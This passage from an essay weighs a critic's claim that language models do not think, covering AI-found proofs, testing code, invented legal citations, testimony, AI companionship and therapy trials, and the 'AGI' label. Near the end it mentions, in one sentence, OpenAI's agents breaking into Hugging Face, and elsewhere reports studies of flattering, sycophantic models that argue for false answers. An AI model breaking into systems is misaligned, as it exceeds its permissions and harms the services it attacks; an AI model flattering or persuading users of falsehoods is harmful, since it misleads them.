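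Models clearly build on human ideas, but so do mathematicians. Sauer says mathematicians are reputed to have only a few tricks each, which they keep reusing. He still calls the two solutions "deeply creative", because seeing that a known trick applies to an apparently unrelated problem is often the hard part. In May, for example, an OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to disprove a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Liu reports that many mathematicians thought the method new enough for a top journal.

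If any new combination of old ideas counts as already present in language, then so does nearly everything people have discovered.

### Agents that write their own prompts

Salvaggio's description of the human as the first and last node in the network suits a simple chat, in which the user asks a question, the model answers and the user reads the reply. An agent combines a model with software that Liu calls a harness. When the model's text contains a request to search the literature or run a program, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The text that the model works from, called its context, therefore keeps growing:

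context₁ = the user's problem
contextₜ₊₁ = contextₜ + the model's new text + the result of any tool

After a hundred rounds, the user may have written only a tiny part of the context. The rest can include calculations, theorems from published papers and error messages from Lean. The model still depends on what is in its prompt window, as Salvaggio says, but it is no longer limited to what a person put there.

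Some harnesses also assign writing and checking to separate agents. In a system called Rethlas, one agent writes a proof and another looks for errors and gaps without seeing how the first arrived at it. The first agent then revises the proof, and they continue until the second finds nothing wrong. Both work in ordinary mathematical English. Liu, who helped build Rethlas and a more elaborate system called Pharos, compares the two systems with models working alone.

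| Problem | Model alone | Model in a harness |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5 in Rethlas: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A question in combinatorics | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete answer | GPT-5.6 Sol in Rethlas: counterexample in 5 hours |
| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra with expert guidance: no solution | GPT-6 Astra in Pharos: proof in 20 hours without guidance |

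These are selected successes, so they don't show how much a harness usually helps. But in the last case, the model succeeded in a loop without a person in it after failing with an expert's help.

In these systems, the checker connects the model's words with the truth, but it can only accept or reject what it receives. The model contributes by producing candidates worth checking. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to arrange a thousand characters from an alphabet of a hundred, so a program that typed at random would never produce a long proof that Lean accepts.

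People still choose the problems and build the harnesses, and sometimes they do much more. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so that result is weak evidence of what a model can do alone. A clearer case is a new algorithm for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Aaronson quotes its three human authors, who say AI generated the main ideas with minimal intellectual help. The three then verified and simplified the argument.

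### Proof and understanding

Salvaggio may be right in another sense, if knowledge means understanding. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 checking every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none to offer. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Liu likewise thinks that people who understand an AI-assisted proof and explain it to others contribute more to human understanding than those who used AI to find it.

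This is a good reason to value human readers, but it doesn't support the claim about new knowledge. Fortnow knew the theorem was true before he understood why. Similarly, anyone who trusts Lean can now know that the permanent has no efficient algebraic method without supplying any part of the argument.

Salvaggio could better reply that a proof resembles code. He already accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and a proof in Lean is a kind of code. He can therefore grant that models discover theorems and still deny that they show discernment, because a checker can verify whether they have succeeded without anyone having to weigh experience or decide what matters.

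But a checker doesn't show an agent which approach to try next. Liu points out that researchers get little feedback along the way, because it is hard to tell whether a partial result is worth anything, and one bad lemma can waste all the work that depends on it. When several of its plans fail, Rethlas looks for the obstacles they share and uses them to form new plans. This is a limited form of the discernment Salvaggio describes, although the system's designers instructed it to do so. Mathematics therefore provides some evidence that AI systems can judge which approaches to a problem are promising, but much weaker evidence that they can judge which problems matter, because people posed the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's trial.

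### Tasks without a checker

Training with verifiable rewards favours tasks that a program can mark, and a checker also helps while a system is working. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that its attempts are independent. After k attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

For k = 300, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 95%. If the task is to prove a theorem, the system can use a proof checker to discard the failures and keep a correct proof. If the task is to advise a family on whether to move an elderly parent into care, somebody still has to recognise the good advice among the 300 answers.

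In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. We would expect this chasm if models owe much of their success to checkers, and it limits what the mathematical results can show about general intelligence. Chen and colleagues can count the theorems as strong evidence of depth in one domain, but they need other evidence for practical reasoning.

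An answer can be easy to check but hard to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says he doesn't expect a proof of P ≠ NP, the better-known relative of VP ≠ VNP, in his lifetime, from people or machines. Such a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, and he sees no good way to begin. A reader replies that ruling out every possible arrangement of spheres must once have looked just as hopeless, but mathematicians eventually did it.

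## Where acting as if is enough, and where it is not

A proof that the proof checker Lean accepts is correct whoever or whatever wrote it, and Salvaggio takes a similar view of code. He denies that this is true of practising law, writing a study of police brutality or consoling a lonely person. He gives no rule for telling the two kinds of task apart, though he remarks that some tasks use language to convey something and not just to produce more language.

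### Checking the work or trusting the source

One rule that fits Salvaggio's examples is that an as-if description is enough when the output alone shows whether the task succeeded. A baker who weighs a sack of flour doesn't need to know who filled it. When the output doesn't show this, people look to the source, and their reasons may be quite different.

People could often check the output, but only with a lot of work. A patient could read all the research on her medicine, but she relies on her doctor because the doctor's training is evidence that the advice is good. Knowing the source then takes the place of checking, and the source matters less as checking gets easier.

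In other cases, the source is part of what people want. If a neighbour breaks your window, you may want an apology. A stranger could write you a note with exactly the words the neighbour would have used, but it wouldn't be an apology, because an apology has to come from the person who did the damage.

Better machines and better checks can reduce our need to rely on a source the way the patient relies on her doctor, but they can't change where the source's words come from.

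### Code

Even for code, checking the output proves less than Salvaggio suggests. Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and the program only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. It would pass a test that uses 2023, 2024 and 2028, but it would wrongly count 2100 as a leap year, because the last year of a century is one only if it is divisible by 400.

Passing a test shows that a program works for the inputs in that test. To conclude anything about other inputs, we need to know how the tester chose them. If a program fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet, and the tester picks n of those inputs at random, the chance that it passes every test is

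(1 − p)ⁿ

The leap-year program is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so p is 0.0075. It still has about a 10% chance of passing 300 random tests. Random testing is also a poor way to check security, because an attacker looks for an input that makes the program fail. And no test can show that the user asked for the right program. Salvaggio gives the example of a finance program that suits a single man but not a single mother.

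People who write code by hand leave the same gaps. A team may trust an experienced colleague's program beyond what the tests cover, because her earlier programs rarely failed. It can trust a model's program in the same way once the model has a comparable record. Who or what wrote the program matters here only as evidence of whether it works, so Salvaggio is right that "can code" and "behaves as if it can code" mean nearly the same thing, since a machine that reliably writes working programs in response to new requests has the ability to code.

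### Law

Salvaggio's legal example is the bar exam. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, disputed the ranking in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) because it compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. He estimated that GPT-4 would be at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time test takers. Among those who passed, he estimated it would be at about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays.

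Even by the lowest of these estimates, GPT-4 did about as well overall as a typical person who passed. But the exam gives candidates the facts and asks them to apply the law, whereas a practising lawyer has to find relevant decisions and rely on them in front of a judge. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

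Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, with 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In a Georgia case that Charlotin lists, both a prosecutor and a judge relied on invented cases, and the state's supreme court threw out the judge's order.

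These figures don't measure how often models invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write and the database leaves out inventions that no court noticed. AI use has also grown quickly. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Error rates are available for some specialised research tools, which retrieve legal documents before they answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that such tools still hallucinated 17–33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Tools may have improved since then.

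Other mistakes are harder to find than an invented case. Hicks matches each kind with what would catch it:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Looking it up in a database |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| A decision that a court has since overturned | A citator, a tool that tracks what later courts did with a decision |
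| Giving up a point or leaving out an argument that would have helped | Review by someone familiar with the client's situation |

Recent tests of AI-written briefs found mistakes that a simple look-up would miss, because the cases were real and the errors could pass for ordinary legal writing. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to, left out strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

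This supports Salvaggio's claim that current systems don't fully behave as if they know the law, but not his further claim that a model could behave that way and still not know it, because all of these failures are in behaviour. A lawyer who knows the case can find them all by reading the brief, though this takes time. So for the quality of a legal argument, the source matters mainly in the way it does with the patient's doctor.

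But clients want more from a lawyer than good arguments. She owes them loyalty and confidentiality, and can lose her licence if she betrays them. The judge in Manhattan could punish the two lawyers but not ChatGPT. A brief with no lawyer behind it could be just as well argued, but nobody would be answerable for it. This limits what a model can do alone, although it has little to do with thought. A company could accept liability for a machine's legal work, as manufacturers do for lifts, without anyone having to decide whether the machine thinks.

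### Testimony

Salvaggio doubts that a model could write about police brutality as if it had been hit with a baton. Many people who write studies of the subject have never been hit with one either, and rely on interviews with people who have. His point applies best to the witnesses they interview.

A witness's account is evidence because the event helped to cause it. She says that the officer hit the man because she saw it happen, and she probably wouldn't have said so otherwise. Let B be the hypothesis that the officer hit him and R the report that he did. In terms of odds, Bayes's rule is

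P(B | R) / P(not B | R) = [P(R | B) / P(R | not B)] × [P(B) / P(not B)]

Suppose the odds that an officer hit someone during an arrest are even before a witness speaks. If she would report a blow 80% of the time when there was one and 4% of the time when there wasn't, her report raises the odds to 20 to 1. A language model asked for a first-person account of the same arrest, with a blow from a baton, will write one whether or not the officer hit anybody, so its account doesn't change the odds, even if it matches the witness's word for word.

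In June 2026, Techdirt reported that a website called News-USA Today had, within two months, quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A real staff member might well have agreed with some of the quotations, but they were still worthless as reports of what anyone there thought, because nobody there had said them.

The problem with these accounts, however, is that they have no connection to the event, not that they were produced without thought. A security camera doesn't think, but its footage of an arrest may be better evidence than any witness's memory. A novelist's invented account of a beating is no evidence that a particular officer hit someone, however much thought went into it. A perfect copy of the witness, made this morning, would have the same apparent memories and describe the blow with the same conviction, but would not have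 been there. Testimony therefore shows that origin can matter a great deal, but it gives no reason to think that language models lack minds. If a model had access to the camera's footage and described it accurately, its report would be connected to the event and could be good evidence.

Unlike a camera, a witness can answer questions. A lawyer can ask her what the officer said beforehand or where the other people were standing, and she can search her memory for details she hadn't mentioned. A model that had invented the scene could only invent more of it. People also read victims' accounts to learn what a beating is like. A model might describe the pain vividly, using what many victims have written, and a reader could learn from that as she might from a good novel. But she would be wrong to think she had listened to someone who suffered it, which is much of what many readers and victims want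 from an account.

### The same words with a different label

Consolation is the hardest of Salvaggio's cases, because the person seeking comfort seems to be the best judge of whether it worked. He thinks a machine can give her language but not presence. He doesn't define presence, and no experiment on users could show directly whether anyone is there. But if presence matters to her, the same words should comfort her more when she believes a person wrote them.

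*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. The researchers attributed some replies to a person and others to AI. Participants found the replies attributed to a person more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The benefit shrank if participants suspected that the person had used AI. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, where it should matter most whether anyone shares the feeling.

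The result supports Salvaggio's view that people value presence. No person wrote the replies under either label, so actual human presence can't explain the difference. This also supports his suggestion that a user may be comforted by her own projection, but it shows that projection can work, at least for one exchange.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* varied the real author as well as the label, using replies from ChatGPT and from physicians on an online forum. ChatGPT's replies scored 3.25 for empathy on average, and the physicians' 2.60. Participants also rated replies higher when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was, so they valued a human source separately from the wording. The highest ratings went to ChatGPT's replies labelled as a physician's.

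People may therefore want a reply from a human even when they prefer an AI's words. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose between human and AI replies, which were truthfully labelled. In three of the four studies, participants read about an upsetting or happy event, imagined it had happened to them and picked a reply from a deck marked "human" or "AI". They chose the human deck 57–62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when the human writers were student research assistants. The gap fell to about 0.2 points when the researchers used the best human replies from earlier work, some by trained crisis responders.

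Wenger and colleagues conclude that people can benefit from AI empathy even though they tend to avoid it. That seems right for short written replies. But in these three studies, the human replies were also stock answers, written beforehand for anyone who might read about the event. Neither option offered the company of someone who was listening, so the studies compare human and AI text and provide little evidence about the effect of a listener's presence.

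### Weeks of conversation

Human company may matter more over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to spend two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than keeping the journal did, but did not reduce their loneliness any more.

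Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a shortage of kind words can't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suggests that the students needed to receive support and also to give it, which they did more often with a person. The result is the best evidence for Salvaggio's distinction between language and presence, although it comes from one trial of one chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had already met briefly, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. It also cites a study in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. Li's colleague Elizabeth Dunn says chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, than to students surrounded by potential friends.

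Larger trials have found little lasting benefit from a chatbot's company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to versions of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it act warmer and seek a relationship with some participants, and act more distant with others. The warmer versions put people in a better mood at first and made them sadder when conversations ended. After four weeks, they had made no detectable difference to participants' emotional health or social connection. About 23% of participants showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less.

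This fits Salvaggio's picture of a user who feels connected without gaining the usual benefits of connection. But Kirk and colleagues had no comparison group that talked to people, and four weeks of short conversations with a human stranger might not have improved anyone's health either.

The same problem affects a four-week trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but spending slightly less time with other people. Since every group used a chatbot, the season or the holidays could have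 caused both changes.

Participants who used ChatGPT longest each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the others, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for their starting levels. But participants largely decided how long to talk, so increasing loneliness may have led to heavier use. Participants who used either voice version were less lonely than those who used text, though this advantage faded with heavy use. A voice may make a chatbot feel more present, but the trial can't show whether that explains the difference, because the voice versions also had different instructions about how to behave.

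The longest study followed users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 of them and reached 439 again about a year later. Those who had stayed closely engaged with their chatbots tended to report lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. This is the isolation that Salvaggio fears. But the associations were small, and Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use and time spent with people in the same survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbots displaced friends or whether people with fewer friends kept talking to chatbots.

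### Therapy without a therapist

In Salvaggio's example, a therapist and a user disagree about whether a consoling machine works. Clinical trials can at least measure whether symptoms improve. Researchers at Dartmouth built a therapy chatbot, Therabot, and trained it on therapeutic dialogues that experts had prepared. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports a 2025 trial of Therabot with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

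National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that depression scores fell by 6.1 points after four weeks with Therabot, compared with 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. A fall of 5 points on this questionnaire makes a meaningful difference to a patient. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. Users rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

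If we judge therapy by symptoms, Therabot worked. The trial doesn't show that it worked as well as a person, because no group was treated by a human therapist. Participants also knew whether they were receiving treatment, and hope alone can improve answers to a questionnaire. Staff also read Therabot's messages after it sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times.

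*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and questionnaires alone in a study of 185 adults. Both chatbots reduced depression more than questionnaires alone did, with no significant difference between the two. There was no significant effect on anxiety or well-being.

These trials support Salvaggio's concession that a machine can provide useful language, but they don't test presence. A self-help book can also teach someone to question her gloomiest thoughts, but it doesn't keep her company. In Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Jacobson, who helped lead the trial, says there is "no replacement for in-person care" but that there are far too few therapists. For someone who would otherwise get no treatment, the relevant question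 is whether Therabot is better than nothing.

### The functionalist's reply

A functionalist can accept that machines fail as witnesses or friends, because those failures are differences in function. A machine can produce the same sentence as a witness or a friend without having the same causal role.

Consolation is a good example. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that we can judge from someone's empathy how close they are to us and what to expect from them later, and that the signal weakens when empathy takes little effort or is automated. A friend who sits up with you all night gives up her sleep. She will probably ask next week how you are, and she may need you to do the same for her one day. A chatbot may offer better words, but it gives up nothing to offer them, and you can't return the favour. If these differences are what Salvaggio means by presence, then presence is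 a set of causal relations, and a functionalist can readily accept that a chatbot lacks it. Li's explanation of the student trial is functional in the same way.

Salvaggio's examples are therefore evidence against behaviourism, or against anyone who treats fluent text as proof that a system can fill any human role, but they don't refute functionalism. They also don't show that language models can't think, because a thinking person can fail in these roles too. A prisoner who writes you kind letters can't sit at your bedside, and a legal scholar without a licence can't represent you in court.

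Testimony needs a slightly different reply, because the witness and her perfect copy have the same internal organisation. A functionalist can say that being at the event is a fact about the witness's past, which a theory of her present state of mind isn't meant to cover.

The two sides would still disagree about a machine that had the right relations. Suppose a widower writes every week for ten years to a pen-friend who remembers his stories and asks about his bad knee, and then discovers that she is a program. A behaviourist has to say that she was the friend she seemed to be. A functionalist would ask what had happened inside the program. If it had merely produced a suitable letter each week, the functionalist would say he had been deceived. If his letters had changed lasting states that guided its replies and other choices as concern does in a person, the functionalist could say that it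 had cared about him. Salvaggio could still deny that anyone was there, but he would have to explain what was missing. If his answer is that the program felt nothing, the disagreement is about consciousness, which the letters can't settle.

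## Does calling these systems intelligent mislead people?

The widower was wrong about his pen-friend because nobody had told him she was a program. Salvaggio thinks a name can mislead people even when they know they are using a machine. He fears that people who hear "AGI" will defer to a machine they take to be self-aware, and rely less on working out answers together.

Eddy Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Nature*. Johnson reports that they think some people deny machines could be intelligent because they fear social upheaval, a "heads in the sand" response that Turing had described. They also argue that the systems' growing autonomy makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. Bergen adds that our ignorance of why the systems work matters more as they become more capable.

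These are predictions about consequences, and either could come true whichever theory of mind is correct. An accurate label can still mislead, as when people overeat biscuits because they are correctly labelled low-fat. A false assumption can also be useful, as when instructors teach people to treat every gun as loaded.

Salvaggio is right only if calling a machine intelligent makes people more likely to believe it has awareness or understanding, that belief increases their trust in it, and they end up trusting it more than its reliability justifies.

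### Public beliefs about machine minds

In the summer of 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 American adults whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025). On a scale from 1 to 100, about 43% chose 1, meaning that it clearly does not, and the other 57% allowed some possibility. The median answer was 6. Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for abilities such as memory and reasoning, but only 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear.

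A survey in ten countries gave a very different figure. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 90% rated it at least somewhat intelligent and 75% at least somewhat conscious. But when asked to say in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness. Participants wrote instead about the flow of the conversation or the speed of the replies. Some of the 75% may therefore have meant only that the chatbot was responsive.

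*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reviews earlier opinion polls, which indicate that most people don't believe current AI has subjective experience. Many seem willing to consider that a chatbot might be conscious, but few are firmly convinced. Most people readily call chatbots intelligent, whether or not they have heard the claim that AGI has arrived.

### What descriptions change

A description can change these beliefs if it is long and vivid enough. Allison Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans without expertise in AI to watch either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than the other groups. A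 follow-up with 604 people nine months later gave the same result.

The machine video, which explained how the models generate text, comes closest to testing Salvaggio's preferred vocabulary. It did not make people attribute fewer mental capacities to the models, but in the follow-up it made them less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. A mechanical description may therefore help people stay alert even if it doesn't change their beliefs about machine minds.

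The wording of a product description has less effect than a video. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional AI products, one described in human terms and the other not. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product described in human terms. But in the first of two studies, when participants imagined using the product themselves, they chose the one described as knowing or deciding things about 57% of the time.

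Making the chatbot more humanlike doesn't reliably increase trust either. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave some participants a warm, informal chatbot with a human name and others a neutral one with a robot icon. People found the warm chatbot more humanlike and wrote more to it, but they did not consider it more intelligent or more conscious. In a game that measured trust, they gave both versions almost the same number of points to look after, on average. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and researchers usually consider even 0.2 small. But the humanlike design increased reported trust in Brazil, and one version of it reduced trust in Japan.

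The label "AI" can make people more suspicious. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this in a nationally representative sample of British adults. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), readers gave health information an average trust score of 3.67 when it was labeled as written by AI and 3.80 when it was labeled as written by a person. But they trusted the text actually written by AI more than the text written by people.

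None of these experiments used the term "AGI", and Salvaggio cites none that did. Researchers could easily test the label's effect by giving two groups the same assistant, calling it a language model for one group and AGI for the other, and comparing how often each group followed its bad advice. Without such a result, his claim about the label is a reasonable guess. "AGI" might well impress people more than "AI" does, but it might also frighten them.

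### Intelligence matters more than consciousness

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people who attribute a mind to ChatGPT are more likely to follow its advice. Participants had to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They then saw an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT and could change their own. (The researchers had really taken the advice from earlier participants, so it was right only about 62% of the time.)

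People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, by about three percentage points for every ten points on the intelligence scale. People who thought it was more conscious reported trusting it more in general, but they were not more likely to take its advice (the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10).

Salvaggio worries that people will hear "intelligent" and think "self-aware". But on factual questions, the belief associated with relying on a system is simply that it is intelligent, so the word could encourage reliance even if nobody took it to imply awareness. This is only a correlation, and people may call ChatGPT intelligent because they have already found its advice useful. Beliefs about its feelings might also matter more for advice about a marriage, which is closer to the questions that concern Salvaggio.

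*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 270 Reddit users. Showing people three of an assistant's functions instead of one made it seem more versatile but didn't reliably make them trust it more. People who considered the assistant more intelligent did trust it more, but here too the researchers hadn't caused that difference in belief.

### Too much trust and too little

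People sometimes accept wrong advice from AI systems and sometimes reject correct advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance and under-reliance.

The most worrying evidence of over-reliance comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Their participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. For the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded participants on the fifth. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the model that had always been wrong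 persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

The researchers chose questions that people find hard and told the model to argue for false answers, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead their users. But they show that people may be unable to tell a good adviser from a bad one by talking to it. In many of the cases Salvaggio has in mind, people never learn whether the advice was good. For example, someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice won't find out what would have happened if she had stayed.

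In the fourth experiment, participants also relied more on language models than on human advisers, trusting the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI assistant while answering reasoning questions. Bad advice made them less accurate than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made them more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice has this effect even when it is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy. These results come close to what Salvaggio fears, because he defines intelligence partly by the capacity for doubt. But Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike descriptions of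 the assistant cause people to give up their own judgement.

Other experiments found more under-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI advice was right in 75% of trials. The table shows what participants did, as a share of all trials.

| AI advice | Participant followed it | Participant overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% |

Participants responded appropriately in about 64% of trials, so they would have done better by following the advice every time. They followed 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, which means they could hardly tell the two apart. Interfaces that gave more information made participants follow the advice more often but didn't make them better at judging it. Changing the system's name might raise or lower trust overall, but it presumably wouldn't help people recognise a bad answer either.

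People did much better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with AI help. They didn't take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. But when several AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time.

Conversation seems to be one reason for over-reliance. Jones and colleagues found that a model was much more persuasive when it could discuss a question than when people saw only its answer, and that flattery was the strategy most associated with success. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a flattering chatbot with 2,610 people. Disclosing that it was AI made no measurable difference. Warning that it was sycophantic reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but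 had little effect on how far people followed its advice. Replacing "AGI" with a more modest name probably won't reduce over-reliance much if an explicit warning has so little effect.

Most of these experiments tested individuals over a short period, so they don't measure the loss of shared judgement that Salvaggio fears. Measuring it would require following families, committees or newsrooms for much longer.

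### A tangle of abilities

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, who wrote *Turing cycles*, objects to the terms "intelligence" and "AGI". He thinks the history of twentieth-century intelligence testing shows how easily people treat a tangle of related abilities as a single thing. "AGI" also makes people think of robots from films and television, such as C-3PO, Commander Data and Gort.

For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of "AI". Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Pew didn't ask about "AGI", which may have kept more of its fictional associations because fewer people use the term.

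In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further than Magnus. She calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" and says there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because different abilities can conflict. For example, young children's changeable minds help them learn quickly and flexibly but make them poor long-term planners.

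Eddy Chen and colleagues can answer that their definition requires many abilities, not one underlying power. That is a fair defence, but the practical danger remains. A hospital manager who hears that a system is generally intelligent may judge it as she would a person, and assume that because it excels at mathematics, it also knows when to call a doctor. She would learn more from a list of what it can and can't do.

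### The danger of underrating machines

The policy case against the word "AGI" is partly about money and power. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that companies have made the promise of AGI central to their pitch to investors. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that institutions which overestimate what AI systems understand may give those systems trust, responsibility and authority the systems shouldn't have.

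But people can also underestimate these systems. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that whenever machines acquire an ability once thought uniquely human, we decide that it was merely mechanical. People who do this every time will never be alarmed by anything a machine can do.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues that slogans such as "just autocomplete" have a similar effect. They start from something true about how developers train the models, but lead people to dismiss what a complete system can do with tools. Lin's example is a publisher's policy warning authors that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". The warning is sensible for an unchecked answer, but it leaves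 out whether the system looked up its sources and verified the result.

Underrating a system can be dangerous as well as wasteful. A company that believes an agent only rearranges words may give it passwords it shouldn't have. David Danks, who co-wrote the commentary, tells Johnson that developers are building systems that can affect the world dramatically without a human in between. OpenAI's agents had that kind of effect when they broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in would have been just as serious if they had no thoughts.

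Danks makes a good argument for regulation, but it depends on what the systems can do, not on whether we call them intelligent. If an agent can break into computers, a regulator can require the company to contain it without first deciding whether it has general intelligence. "AGI" is a particularly poor legal trigger because nobody agrees on the threshold. The word may still help persuade a government that the matter is urgent, though a demonstration of what the systems can do would probably be more persuasive.

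### Would "language engine" be better?

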